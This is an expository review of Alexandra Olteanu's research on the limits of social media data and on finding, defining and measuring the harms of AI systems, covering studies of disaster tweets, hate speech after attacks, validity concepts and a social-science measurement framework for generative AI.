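# Alexandra Olteanu on measuring AI harms and the pitfalls of social data

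## Olteanu's career, her early studies and the terms of measurement

Alexandra Olteanu is a computational social scientist at Microsoft Research in Montréal. Her field uses large digital records to study human behavior, and she has spent much of her career on what such records can and cannot show. She began with social data, the digital traces that users produce or that others produce about them, such as posts, links between people, searches and clicks. She now works mostly on AI systems, studying the harm they do and how researchers evaluate and describe them. In both periods, she has asked whether the numbers that researchers and companies take from data to measure public mood, credibility or harm actually measure those things.

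She defended her doctoral thesis, *Probing the Limits of Social Data* (2016), at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where the computer scientist Karl Aberer supervised her. According to Microsoft Research's profile *Alexandra Olteanu*, she was a Social Good Fellow at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center before she joined Microsoft. There she became a founding member of the Montréal FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) team, according to the profile *Alexandra Olteanu* from Mila, a Montréal AI institute where she is an associate member. Her later papers include one on evaluating generative AI, with Hanna Wallach as first author. In 2024 she co-chaired the program of FAccT, the computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, held that June in Rio de Janeiro with Microsoft's support (Microsoft, 2024).

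### Predicting which web pages people will believe

Anyone can publish on the web and few pages get checked, so a program that estimated a page's credibility would be useful. Olteanu, Peshterliev and colleagues (2013) tried to build one in *Web Credibility*. They collected 37 features that earlier work had linked to credibility. Some came from the text, such as the number of question marks, the number of spelling errors and the years of schooling needed to read it. Others described the page's appearance, namely the number of advertisements and the number of style definitions in its code, a rough sign of the effort put into its design. The rest measured popularity, for instance Facebook shares, tweets and PageRank, Google's score for a page based on the links to it.

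The team trained and tested its model on web pages that Microsoft researchers had collected for another study and that had been rated for credibility from 1 to 5. The ratings were based on a definition of a credible page as one "whose information one can accept as the truth without needing to look elsewhere". Of 1,000 pages, 883 were still online and unchanged. The team counted pages rated 4 or 5 as credible and the rest, including the doubtful 3s, as non-credible. By this rule, 60% of the pages were credible. The team used statistical tests to reduce the number of features to 22, then trained a model made of many randomized decision trees on four fifths of the pages and tested it on the remaining 177.

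The model labelled 76% of those pages correctly. Random guessing scored 53%, but a program that called every page credible would have scored around 60%, so the gain is smaller than the first comparison suggests. The model recognized 84% of the credible pages but only 62% of the non-credible ones, so it passed nearly four in ten of the pages that readers should have been warned about. Among the mistakes, Olteanu and colleagues found pages with little text and many shares. The model had treated popularity as a sign of credibility, which misled it on these pages. It was also predicting credibility ratings, and the study did not separately check whether the pages were true.

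### Tweets from disasters

People caught in a flood or a bombing post about it on Twitter, and relief workers and researchers want those posts. In the early 2010s they usually collected them by choosing a few keywords or hashtags by hand, or by taking every tweet with coordinates inside a rectangle on the map. Twitter's live feed returned at most 1% of all traffic, so they could not collect everything first and sort it afterwards. The feed also accepted at most 400 search terms and could not filter by keyword and location together.

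In *CrisisLex* (2014), Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues measured what keyword and location sampling missed. They used both kinds of sample from six disasters in the United States, Canada and Australia, including Hurricane Sandy and the Boston Marathon bombings, and paid online workers to judge whether tweets were relevant to the disaster, with 10,050 tweets labeled for each. The share of relevant tweets, called precision, averaged 85% in the keyword samples and 12% in the location samples. But the keywords matched only 33% of the relevant tweets in the location samples, a share called recall. Recall was measured only on tweets with coordinates, because a complete collection might have required labeling 300,000 messages for every minute of traffic. If people who share their location write differently from other users, the true figure is different.

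The team's remedy was a word list that would work for disasters in general. They took single words and two-word phrases that occurred in at least 0.5% of the tweets and scored each by how strongly it pointed to relevant ones. One of the scores they tried, for a term *t*, was

log₂ [ p(*t* | relevant) / p(*t* | not relevant) ],

where p(*t* | relevant) is the share of relevant tweets that contain the term. A term four times as common in relevant tweets as in the others scores 2. They converted the scores to ranks, averaged a term's ranks over the disasters in which it appeared, and multiplied the result by 1/(1 + e^(−n/2)), where n is the number of those disasters. The factor is about 0.6 for a term from a single disaster and above 0.9 for a term from five or more, so it holds down words like "Boston".

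In some versions, workers then removed names and words with no specific connection to disasters. Surprisingly, removing the names lowered both precision and recall. Another optional step dropped terms that mostly appeared in the same tweets as a higher-scoring term, so that each of the 400 terms on the list would find new tweets. During a new disaster, the program would use the list to collect tweets for three hours and then add hashtags that recurred in them.

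To test the method on one disaster, the team built the list from the other five. Combined with the hand-picked keywords, one version found 74% of the relevant tweets at a precision of 42%, and a more selective version found 56% at a precision of 61%. Both are large gains over the 33% found by the keywords alone, but they also bring in more irrelevant tweets, so an emergency office with two people reading tweets might well prefer the old keywords. The team had also chosen these versions from about 700 by their scores on the same six disasters, so the gain could be smaller on a seventh.

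A side finding may matter more for Olteanu's later work. Keyword samples contained more tweets from news organizations and fewer from eyewitnesses than the location samples did, while the list kept the mix closer to the original. The number of eyewitnesses counted in a keyword sample therefore depends partly on which keywords were chosen.

Most disaster researchers had studied one event and written as if their findings applied to others. In *What to Expect When the Unexpected Happens*, Olteanu, Vieweg and Castillo (2015) applied one method to 26 crises of 2012 and 2013, from earthquakes in Italy to a nightclub fire in Brazil. They searched an archived 1% sample of Twitter by keyword for each crisis. Workers, from the affected country where possible, then labelled about 1,000 tweets from each by type of information and by source. The source was whoever the information originally came from,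 so a television channel's tweet quoting an official was labelled as government.

| | Category | Average share | Range over the 26 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Other useful information | 32% | 7–59% |
| | Sympathy and emotional support | 20% | 3–52% |
| | Affected individuals | 20% | 5–57% |
| | Donations and volunteering | 10% | 0–44% |
| | Caution and advice | 10% | 0–34% |
| | Infrastructure and utilities | 7% | 0–22% |
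| Source | News media and blogs | 42% | 18–77% |
| | Outsiders | 38% | 3–65% |
| | Eyewitnesses | 9% | 0–54% |
| | Government | 5% | 1–13% |
| | Non-governmental organizations | 4% | 0–17% |
| | Business | 2% | 0–9% |

The differences between crises matter more than the averages. Eyewitnesses wrote over half the tweets about the 2013 haze in Singapore but none of those about a factory building collapse in Bangladesh that year. Even the tweets about two typhoons in the Philippines, Pablo and Yolanda, differed considerably.

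Some of the variation was related to the type of crisis. Caution and advice made up at most 3% of the tweets in human-caused crises, and at least 4% in every natural one except the meteor over Russia, which nobody had predicted. Requests and offers of help were at most 10% in the human-caused crises and reached 44% after Typhoon Yolanda. The twelve crises with the most eyewitness tweets all affected a wide area. Government tweets were most common where a crisis developed slowly and officials had warnings to issue. Olteanu and colleagues also used a program to group the crises by their mix of information, and it tended to put the human-caused ones together.

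It is hard to say which trait of a crisis produces these patterns, because every human-caused crisis in the set was sudden and confined to a small area, while nearly every natural one was widespread. The set included no wars or long political crises. The labels also add some error. Workers and researchers labeled the source differently in 17% of a test sample, about as often as two of the researchers disagreed with each other. The workers' most common mistake was to label an eyewitness as an outsider or as media, so the 9% figure for eyewitnesses is probably too low. The keyword search may have lowered it further.

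Olteanu included both disaster studies in the thesis and concluded there that findings from one data set may not hold for another. Another chapter covers tests of recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or films, on six data sets. Their performance varied between data sets and between groups of users within a data set, so a single overall score often didn't show which users got good recommendations and which got bad ones.

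### From social data to the harms of search and recommendation

Whom a system serves badly is a question of fairness. Olteanu raised it with researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines and recommender systems, at a workshop in Paris on 25 July 2019. She edited the workshop's papers with three colleagues (Olteanu, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2019), in *Proceedings of FACTS-IR 2019*). FACTS-IR stands for fairness, accountability, confidentiality, transparency and safety in information retrieval. Participants heard talks in the morning and drafted a research agenda in small groups in the afternoon. Roegiest, Lipani and colleagues (2019), in *FACTS-IR*, then published the agenda.

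The agenda contains no experiments, and much of it concerns things the field wanted to measure but had not yet defined. The group on fairness held that no single definition of fairness would be enough. Before an election, it may be fair to give every party equal prominence in the results, while for a scientific question it may be fair to always put the most recent version of a theory first. On a shopping site, the customer wants the best product at the lowest price, the owner wants the highest margin, and each producer wants to beat the others, so a ranking that is fair to one may be unfair to another. The group expected many competing measures of fairness and asked for methods to decide which measure suits which case.

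Another group wanted researchers to establish what kinds of harm search and recommendation cause, and then to find reliable ways of tracing the effects outside the system, in people's lives. They acknowledged that this would be hard. The same item can be harmless to one person and hurtful to another, such as a diaper advertisement shown to someone whose newborn has just died. A patient who searches for symptoms and misses a relevant result may decide against a treatment they need, and the damage may appear long afterwards, when many other things have happened to them. Attempts to reduce harm can also cause it. If a study showed that moderating violent content hurts some demographic groups more than others, employers might stop hiring from those groups.

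Roegiest and colleagues also examined how the field of information retrieval evaluates its systems. Researchers compare systems on fixed collections of documents and queries, with human judgements of which documents are relevant. The people who make those judgements may not resemble the users. In some cases, people who did not read blogs had judged the results of blog searches, and developers then tuned their systems to scores based on such judgements.

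### Construct, operationalization and validity

Two weeks before the workshop, Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2019) had published a vocabulary for these problems in *Social Data*, a review of what goes wrong in research on such data. They took the basic terms from the social sciences and explain them using an imaginary researcher who wants to test whether self-esteem rises with age by studying people's posts.

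Self-esteem is a *construct*, something abstract that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. They can observe only the posts, so they have to turn a definition of self-esteem into a procedure for measuring it, such as counting phrases that express confidence. This step is called *operationalization*. Even if the count goes up with age, the conclusion that self-esteem does too may be wrong.

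*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is said to capture. A count meant to measure self-esteem may instead measure a local custom if older users belong to communities where everyone writes in a confident tone and newcomers pick it up. The count would then rise with age even if self-esteem did not. A platform's design can also distort the count by prompting people to write one kind of thing rather than another. The short, widely shared pages in the credibility study are a real example of this problem.

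*Internal validity* is the degree to which a study's analysis of its measurements supports its conclusion. A filter meant to clean the text may accidentally delete words that express confidence. A classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, may have learned to recognize self-esteem only in the young. Olteanu and colleagues list this under internal validity, though it could equally be called a failure of construct validity, since the program doesn't measure the same thing at every age. A clearer case is a researcher who measures everyone perfectly, finds that today's sixty-year-olds have more self-esteem than today's twenty-year-olds, and concludes that self-esteem grows with age. Those sixty-year-olds may have been just as sure of themselves at twenty. To find out, the researcher would have to follow the same people over the years.

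*External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, platforms, times or settings. Even if the researcher follows the same users for years, with a sound measure and analysis, people who chose that platform may differ from the general population, and they may behave differently online than they do elsewhere. A finding can also stop holding over time, and the review's example is Google Flu Trends, Google's attempt to track influenza from people's searches.

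How much external validity a study needs depends on its purpose. A team that wants to rank photos better on one photo-sharing site doesn't need its results to hold on other sites. But if researchers use social media to study a country's health, their findings should not depend on which site they chose.

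## Checking a conclusion drawn from social media data

Olteanu and colleagues use an imaginary study in *Social Data* to show how to check a conclusion. A researcher plans to count spelling errors in people's posts to find out whether dyslexia is more common in some regions of a country than in others. The researcher decides what kind of question this is and which kinds of validity the answer needs, then looks for distortions in the source of the data and at every stage of handling the data.

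Some questions are about a platform itself, such as how to improve its search engine. The dyslexia question is about everyone who lives in the region, so the study has to use the platform's users to represent them. Its conclusion depends on all three kinds of validity. Not everyone with dyslexia shows it in their writing, so the study can at best measure the cases that are visible there. The program that counts errors has to distinguish those caused by dyslexia from those caused by haste or poor schooling. The results for users may also not hold for residents who never post.

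### Who posts, and what they post about

The review sorts the distortions in social data by source. Olteanu and colleagues worked through the dyslexia example for population, content, platform design and norms. The other rows below apply their definitions to the same example.

| Source of bias | How it could distort the dyslexia estimate |
|---|---|
| Population | Users in one region may be younger than users in another |
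| Behavior | People who find writing hard may read posts and write none |
| Content | People take more care over spelling in some situations than in others |
| Links | A sample built from the friends of known users may over-represent one school or support group |
| Time | If the platform adds a spell-checker halfway through, dyslexia will seem to decline |
| Platform design | A spell-checker removes errors before anyone can count them, above all if it is on by default |
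| Norms | People proofread on a job site and may not bother on an anonymous forum |

Olteanu's studies show how large some of these distortions can be. For *Characterizing the Demographics Behind the #BlackLivesMatter Movement* (2015), Olteanu, Weber and Gatica-Perez collected 3.54 million tweets with the movement's hashtag from about 880,000 users. They took random samples of these users and paid online workers to classify about 6,000 accounts from profile screenshots. About 5% belonged to organizations, which tweeted roughly three times as often as individuals. African Americans were the largest group among the individuals, while whites made up about 40% and Asians 4%.

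These shares depended on whom the team sampled and when. African Americans made up as much as 60% of the individuals with more than 25 tweets. Their share was lowest among people with fewer than five tweets and during peaks of attention, which mostly followed police killings. About 62% of users had tweeted only once, so a researcher who counts tweets will get a different racial makeup from one who counts users. Data collected only around the peaks will contain a smaller share of African Americans. The workers judged race from profiles, so the figures describe perceived race and exclude people whose profiles gave no clue.

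Conclusions drawn from social media data also depend on what people choose to post about. *Comparing Events Coverage in Online News and Social Media*, a 2015 paper by Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, compared how the two kinds of media covered climate change over 17 months and hundreds of news events, including awareness campaigns, natural disasters, and government meetings and publications. News outlets and social media users differed in what triggered their attention, in the actions they covered and in what they treated as newsworthy. Tweet counts and press coverage of climate change are therefore poor guides to each other.

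### Collecting and cleaning the posts

The dyslexia researcher cannot collect posts by searching for words that people might misspell, because a search for "definitely" finds people who spelled it correctly and misses the people the study is about. The researcher also has to assign each user to a region, and the coordinates attached to posts are an imperfect guide. In one study of three platforms that Olteanu and colleagues cite, the assumption that people post from near home held only about 75% of the time.

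Cleaning the data can do more damage than collecting it. Programs that analyze text often correct its spelling first and reduce words to their stems, so that "leaves" and "leaving" both become "leav". This is harmless for many purposes, but here it would erase the errors that the researcher wants to count.

Suppose the posts survive all this and a classifier labels each user as dyslexic or not. Researchers often just add up such labels, and the review warns that a program built to label individuals may be a bad tool for estimating how common something is. Simple arithmetic shows why. If a share *p* of users have dyslexia, and the classifier detects a share *s* of them but also wrongly labels a share *f* of everyone else, the measured rate is

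*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 5%, *s* at 80% and *f* at 10%, the measured rate is 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate. Suppose a second region has just as much dyslexia but more people writing in a second language, so that *f* is 15%. Its measured rate is about 18%, and the researcher would report a regional difference that does not exist. To separate dyslexia from other causes of error, Olteanu and colleagues suggest using texts by people known to have it. Because *f* can differ between regions, it would also help to collect texts by people without dyslexia from every region.

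### Estimating what follows an experience

Many researchers go beyond counting and try to work out what causes what. People who say they take Xanax, a drug for anxiety, may later mention panic attacks more often than other people do, but they were probably anxious before they took it. An experimenter could avoid this problem by assigning the drug at random, but a researcher using old tweets can only compare people who seemed similar before some of them took it.

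Olteanu, Varol and Kıcıman tried this in their 2017 paper *Distilling the Outcomes of Personal Experiences* for 39 experiences, from taking Xanax to getting divorced. They searched public English tweets from spring 2014 for people who reported an experience in the first person, so "I took Xanax" counted and "buy Xanax online" did not. They compared these people with others who reported a different experience of the same general kind. For gout, the comparison group was people with other diseases, such as kidney stones. They assigned each person in the comparison group a random date in place of the date of the experience.

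The next step was to estimate each user's *propensity score*, the probability that someone with that user's past would report the experience:

*p*(*H*) = P(*Z* | *H*).

*Z* is the experience, and *H* records which common words and two-word phrases the user had tweeted before it. A program learned the scores from the data. Two people with equal scores may have tweeted about quite different things. But if *H* captures everything relevant, which of them had the experience is effectively random, so comparing them is fair.

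The team sorted users into ten groups by score. Within each group, they took the share of people who used a given word after the experience and subtracted the share of comparison users who used it after their random date. Averaged over the groups, this difference estimates

E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)],

the probability that people would later use the word if they had the experience, minus the probability if they had not. People who reported gout were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention a "flare up" and 2.9 points more likely to mention uric acid, which causes the disease.

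Paid workers then judged whether the words were relevant to the experience. On average, 55% to 100% of the ten most statistically significant words were relevant, depending on the domain. A simpler method, which compared what the same people wrote before and after, did much worse. For diseases, 19% of its top ten words were relevant, compared with 71% for the full method. The simpler method picked up events like Mother's Day, which happened to fall after most people's reports. The full method could discount Mother's Day because it also fell in the comparison group's timeline.

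But a relevant word is not necessarily an effect. The ten most significant words for gout also included "bollock" and "shite". Gout may make people swear, but it is unlikely to make them use British slang, so the gout group probably contained more Britons and the scores did not fully correct for this. Sorting by score removed only about a third of the statistically significant differences in what the groups had tweeted beforehand. In another case, the method listed "chiraq" as an outcome of taking promethazine because a song remix of that name mentions the drug.

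Olteanu and colleagues say that this is not a causal analysis. Twitter does not record everything that affects both the experience and what follows, such as how ill someone is. The method also assumes that one person's experience does not affect another's outcome, but people retweet each other and pick up each other's hashtags. People may also tweet about a consequence before its cause. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, address the related difficulty of estimating effects when users make their own choices.

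### Hate speech after extremist attacks

A terrorist attack affects a whole platform at once, so there is no unaffected group of users to compare with. In *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online*, Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2018) instead estimated what people would have posted had the attack not happened. They studied 13 attacks from March 2016 to June 2017. Eight were Islamist, including the Brussels bombings and the Orlando nightclub shooting, and five were Islamophobic, including the Quebec City mosque shooting.

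Olteanu and her colleagues searched for hundreds of terms and retrieved 45 million messages from Reddit and 107 million tweets from an archive holding 10% of Twitter. They searched broadly, so the collection also includes posts that defend Muslims or discuss racism. Workers labeled each term by its stance, target and severity. Only about 15% of the terms on Twitter and 7% on Reddit were labeled severe, meaning they promoted violence or intimidated people.

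For each term, a statistical model predicted the daily number of posts in the week after an attack. It used the 11 weeks before the attack, two earlier 12-week periods where the data allowed, and series that the attacks did not seem to affect, such as the total number of news articles. The effect was the gap between the actual and the predicted numbers, as a percentage of the prediction:

100 × Σ(*t*ₖ − *c*ₖ) / Σ*c*ₖ,

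where *t*ₖ is the actual number on day *k*, *c*ₖ is the predicted one, and the sums run over seven days. These are the average effects after Islamist attacks, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Type of speech | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech against Muslims | +3.0 (1.7 to 4.4) | +2.9 (2.4 to 3.3) |
| Severe terms about Muslims and Arabs | +10.1 (1.4 to 18.9) | +6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) |
| Speech against hate | +1.8 (0.7 to 3.0) | +2.9 (2.4 to 3.4) |

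The increases look small because the team added 1,000 to every daily count before calculating them. It did this because some terms were so rare that the model predicted negative numbers of posts. With this adjustment, a term that doubled from 30 posts a day to 60 would show up as a rise of about 3%. The direction of the effects is still informative, but a figure of 3% in the table does not mean that hate speech rose by 3%.

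Islamophobic attacks had no such consistent effect. Use of severe terms fell on both platforms after a shooting in Olathe, Kansas, and only the Finsbury Park attack in London produced the pattern seen after Islamist attacks. Even that case is doubtful, because the attacker drove a van into people near a mosque and one of the terms classed as promoting violence was "attack mosque". The search matched posts containing both words, so it would have caught ordinary news reports. Olteanu and colleagues acknowledge that labeling terms instead of whole messages adds such errors.

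Timing is another weakness. The Manchester Arena bombing and the Portland train attack, both on the list, were four days apart, so the week after the first includes the second. Platforms also delete hateful posts, which is why the team trusted the increases it measured more than the decreases. Overall, the rise in severe speech after Islamist attacks is believable, since it appears on both platforms, but the findings on Islamophobic attacks are weak.

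### Equal scores, different errors

Researchers usually judge a hate speech detector by a score such as precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Olteanu, Talamadupula and Varshney (2017), in *The Limits of Abstract Evaluation Metrics*, found that precision can be a poor guide to what users think of the detector. People's view of the output could vary with their own characteristics even when precision was the same.

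Two detectors might each flag 100 posts and be wrong about ten. One wrongly flags ten jokes between friends, and the other flags ten posts by people describing abuse they have received. Both have a precision of 90%, but someone who has been a target of abuse may find the second much worse. *How do you feel?* (2023) pursued this idea by measuring how much users value a system that can reject a machine's decision about hate speech.

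Recent papers describe other problems that a single score can hide. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out that a model with good scores may still do badly when its output decides whether a platform allows a post, flags it, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) warns that a common average of precision and recall may hide differences between languages, especially those with little data, such as Basque and Amharic.

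The choice of test posts also affects which detector looks best. *HateDay* (2024) tested detectors on tweets representative of a single day. Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring abusive comments, often did best, although academic classifiers had beaten it on the usual test sets. In Nigeria, however, an open-source classifier did better, so the overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a detector for Nigerian posts.

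### Consent and harm

Even a valid dyslexia study could hurt people, because it would infer a condition that users never disclosed. Olteanu and colleagues argue that posting in public is not consent to research. Accepting a platform's terms of use isn't either, since these rarely describe a particular study. Asking millions of people for consent is impractical, so a researcher has to limit the harm in other ways, such as by publishing regional rates and keeping individuals' labels private. The classifier is also a risk, because an employer could use it to screen applicants.

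Olteanu and colleagues faced the same problem with race in their #BlackLivesMatter study. They showed workers the profiles through links that soon expired, and offered the labeled accounts only to researchers who signed a commitment not to single out users for their demographic traits or opinions. Requiring a signed commitment cannot stop misuse, but it is better than putting the list online.

### Restricted data and AI-written posts

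In the review, Olteanu and colleagues recommended documenting how a data set came about, repeating studies on other platforms and at other times, and letting outsiders audit the platforms. Most of this depends on access to the platforms' data. They complained in 2019 that platforms limited what researchers could collect, and the limits have since tightened. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data feeds in 2023. A researcher who can afford data from only one platform can still document the data's faults but can't check whether the result holds on other platforms.

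Measurement tools can disappear too. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) draws lessons from the end of Perspective about how to build and govern such tools. If a study relied on a company's classifier and kept no copy of its output, nobody can repeat the measurement once the company withdraws the classifier.

The review's warnings about time and platform design still matter, perhaps more than before. *X-pressing Intimacy* (2026) compared the language of mental health disclosures on Twitter before and after the company was sold. Emotional words fell from 6.7% of the text to 5.6%, but only from 5.4% to 5.3% in the control posts. A researcher who ignored the sale could mistake this for a change in how people feel. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026), a study of how news on social media affects well-being, also cites the review.

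AI-written posts are harder to fit into the procedure. The review covers bots and accounts that mix automated posts with a person's own, and it warns that removing bots is not enough because they influence what people post. But its remedies mostly concern accounts. A real person can now have a chatbot write or correct every post, and deleting suspicious accounts does not address that. In the dyslexia study, a chatbot would act like a spell-checker that also rewrites sentences, and the researcher usually cannot tell who used one. Texts by people known to have dyslexia would still help, but only if those people used the same writing tools as everyone else on the platform.

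## Finding, defining and measuring the harms of an AI system

Unlike the dyslexia researcher, who knows what to look for, a company about to release an AI system often doesn't know whom the system could harm or how, so it has to find the possible harms before it can measure them. It also has to decide what counts as a harm, and people disagree about that.

### Failures of imagination

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked researchers to include a statement of possible social impact in every submission. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) examined the statements in 35 accepted papers. They took the phrase "failure of imagination" from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for forecasts that miss how complicated the future will be.

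Some researchers counted only benefits to companies or governments, or treated harm as something that happens in wars and mass disasters. Others blamed any harm in advance on the engineers and users who might misuse their method, or held that theoretical work was exempt. One team wrote that a failure of its method would have no negative ethical or social consequences. The better statements admitted uncertainty or gave a concrete case, such as harm to people who label data online for a living. Boyarskaya and colleagues described the kinds of mistakes researchers make but did not count how often each occurred.

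Checklists tend to be too general to prevent such mistakes. The team suggests asking who could be affected, how people can interact with the system, and what may happen to them when it is used. Some of the people affected may not be users. For example, a professor rated on Rate My Professors may never visit the site. People may also use a system for something other than its original purpose. Developers first built sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, for product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent.

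### Generating examples of harm

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), a tool for asking such questions systematically. The user describes a planned system, such as one that screens job applicants, and lists ways it could fail. A language model lists the people and organizations the system might affect. AHA! then makes a table with a row for each of them and a column for each failure, and fills each cell with an unfinished short story. One story might ask the reader to imagine being an applicant the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and to complete the sentence "you may be harmed because". Paid online workers and GPT-3, an early large language model, write the endings.

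The team tried this on five imaginary systems, for hiring, loans, social media moderation, detecting toxic language in employees' email, and diagnosing disease. It collected 4,113 examples and judged only 7% to be nonsense or not a harm. The workers had written 63% of these bad examples, even though the team had rejected about 40% of the workers' answers and asked for new ones.

When a moderation system missed toxic posts, the examples more often described *representational harm*, which is harm done by how a social group is portrayed. The examples more often described lost jobs and other opportunities when the system flagged innocent posts. Whether the failure happened once or repeatedly made no significant difference to the examples, perhaps because the wording barely changed, in one case only from "a post" to "posts".

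In the email scenario, workers came up with an average of 13.7 kinds of harm for each affected party, GPT-3 with 14.1, and the two together with 19.2. The combination also did best in the other four scenarios, but it drew on about twice as many examples, which may explain part of the gain.

Nine professionals and academics who work on responsible AI then brainstormed harms for two of the systems and looked at the lists AHA! had generated. All nine found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the stress that moderation puts on human moderators. Several worried about the work of reading hundreds of examples and picking out the important ones, or that product teams would paste the list into a form and stop thinking. Buçinca and colleagues recommend the tool mainly as a second check, after a team has tried to identify harms itself.

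The results show that AHA! produces plausible harms, but not that these harms are likely, because the systems were imaginary and there was no record of real damage to compare with. AHA! can also overlook harm from a system that works as intended or that someone deliberately misuses, because it starts from a system's errors. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) warns that descriptions of harms written by language models may reflect biases in the training data.

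Other tools start from problems that have already occurred. *RiskLens* (2026) describes BLIP, which collects undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles, and Farsight, which shows developers incident reports similar to the prompt they are writing. Reported incidents are stronger evidence than invented ones, but they don't cover kinds of failure that nobody has reported yet.

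### Harms that depend on context

Even a familiar product can cause harms that are hard to list. For *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?* (2020), Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai studied the suggestions a search engine offers while someone types. They used logs of real searches and asked online workers to judge suggestions, varying what the user had typed, what the user might want to know and which suggestions appeared.

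Some suggestions were problematic on their own, and others only in combination with what the user had typed. "Crime statistics", for instance, is a harmless phrase, but many people would object if a search engine suggested it after the name of an ethnic group. An annotator who sees the suggestion without the typed words would approve it, and a list of banned phrases wouldn't catch it either.

The workers also differed in what they found harmful. A large share of searches are rare, and some topics have almost no searches. Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020) point out in a companion paper, *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*, that the number and variety of queries make problematic suggestions very hard to discover, even for the search engine's developers. A test of common queries could therefore give a good score to a system that does most of its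 harm on less common ones.

### Treating people alike or adapting to them

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot in a regional dialect. One person may want the chatbot to answer in the same dialect, as a courtesy. Another may find this mocking, or think everyone should get the same standard English. A company has to choose between these views before it can measure whether its chatbot treats dialect speakers fairly.

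Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) examined this disagreement in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, with five case studies on names, roles, locations, dialect and writing style. They changed these features in the text given to a system and asked people how it should behave. Some wanted it to adapt because social norms and cultures differ, because a feature carries relevant information, or because adapting accommodates the user. Others wanted identical behavior because they believed there was a correct way to write, thought adaptation was unnecessary or too difficult for the system, or feared it would make false assumptions about people.

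Both sides have good reasons, and the right answer may depend on the feature. A name is weak evidence of what someone wants, but a location can be essential to answering a legal question. A test that counts every difference between groups as unfair would penalize a system for correctly telling users in two countries about their different laws.

One way to handle disagreement between annotators is to record it, as Fleisig and colleagues (2023) did in *FairPrism*, a set of 5,000 AI-generated English texts labelled for harms related to gender and sexuality. The labels also cover whether a text is appropriate for different applications. This gives a developer more information than a single label of harmful or harmless, but the developer still has to decide whose judgement to follow.

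### From a concept to a number

Political scientists have long faced the same difficulty with words like "democracy". In 2001 two of them, Robert Adcock and David Collier, described how to get from such a word to a measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) adapted their method to AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. The 20 authors, including Olteanu, published a longer version the following year as *Position* (2025). Their framework has four levels:

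1. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term, such as "demeaning text".
2. The *systematized concept* is the explicit definition that researchers choose, including what observable things count towards it.
3. The *measurement instruments* are whatever produces the measurements, such as a classifier, instructions for annotators or a scoring rule.
4. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

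To measure how much demeaning text a chatbot produces, researchers might first choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and disabled people. They might then define demeaning text as text that dehumanizes or offends these groups, or threatens their security or dignity. Because this definition is still too vague for counting instances, they could use research in linguistics and psychology to derive specific patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease.

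Each pattern gets an *indicator*, a variable that records one observable sign of the concept. Here it is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. If *x*ᵢⱼ is the count of pattern *j* in output *i*, the total is

*D* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ.

The researchers then decide who or what will do the counting. Linguists may be best at spotting the patterns, members of the targeted groups know what it is like to be targeted, and crowd workers cost less but may need more training. The researchers also choose which outputs to count. Ordinary conversations show what a typical user will see, while deliberate attempts to provoke the system may be more useful for building a filter. They can't simply test an unreleased chatbot with what people typed to an older one, because people respond to what a chatbot has just written.

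Wallach and colleagues separate the definition of a harm from the instruments used to measure it, partly so that more people can take part. A disabled user can read a list of patterns and say that something is missing, but would find it much harder to object to a classifier.

An invented example shows how much such an objection can matter. Systems A and B have produced the same number of outputs, and annotators have counted three patterns in them without error. Disabled reviewers then point out a fourth pattern, in which the outputs call disabled people "inspirational". The word can imply that an ordinary life is an achievement if a disabled person leads it, even though it sounds like a compliment.

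| Pattern | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison to animals | 4 | 6 |
| Comparison to objects | 3 | 4 |
| Comparison to a disease | 1 | 2 |
| **Total for three patterns** | **8** | **12** |
| "Inspirational" | 9 | 2 |
| **Total for four patterns** | **17** | **14** |

System A looks better under the old definition and worse under the new one, although the outputs are the same. More careful counting would not have revealed the problem. The ranking also depends on counting all patterns equally. If each "inspirational" has weight *w* and each instance of the other patterns has weight 1, A scores 8 + 9*w* and B scores 12 + 2*w*, so A is worse only when *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Someone who thinks that comparing people to vermin is twice as bad as calling them inspirational would still prefer A.

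### Seven ways to check a measurement

There is no agreed true amount of demeaning text to compare the total with. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend seven kinds of evidence, all of them established in the social sciences. They can be grouped by what they test:

| What it tests | Kind of validity | Question about the count of demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| The definition and the instruments | Face | Do they look reasonable? |
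| | Content | Do the patterns cover the important parts of the concept, and do the instruments count those patterns? |
| Fit with other measurements | Convergent | Is the count similar to that of a trusted classifier for the same patterns? |
| | Discriminant | Does it differ from a measure of text that is merely hostile? |
| Fit with what is already known | Hypothesis | Does it confirm that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints? |
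| | Predictive | Can it predict which users' messages mentioned the groups? |
| Effects of measuring | Consequential | Could a filter based on it block disabled people who want help writing about their own lives? |

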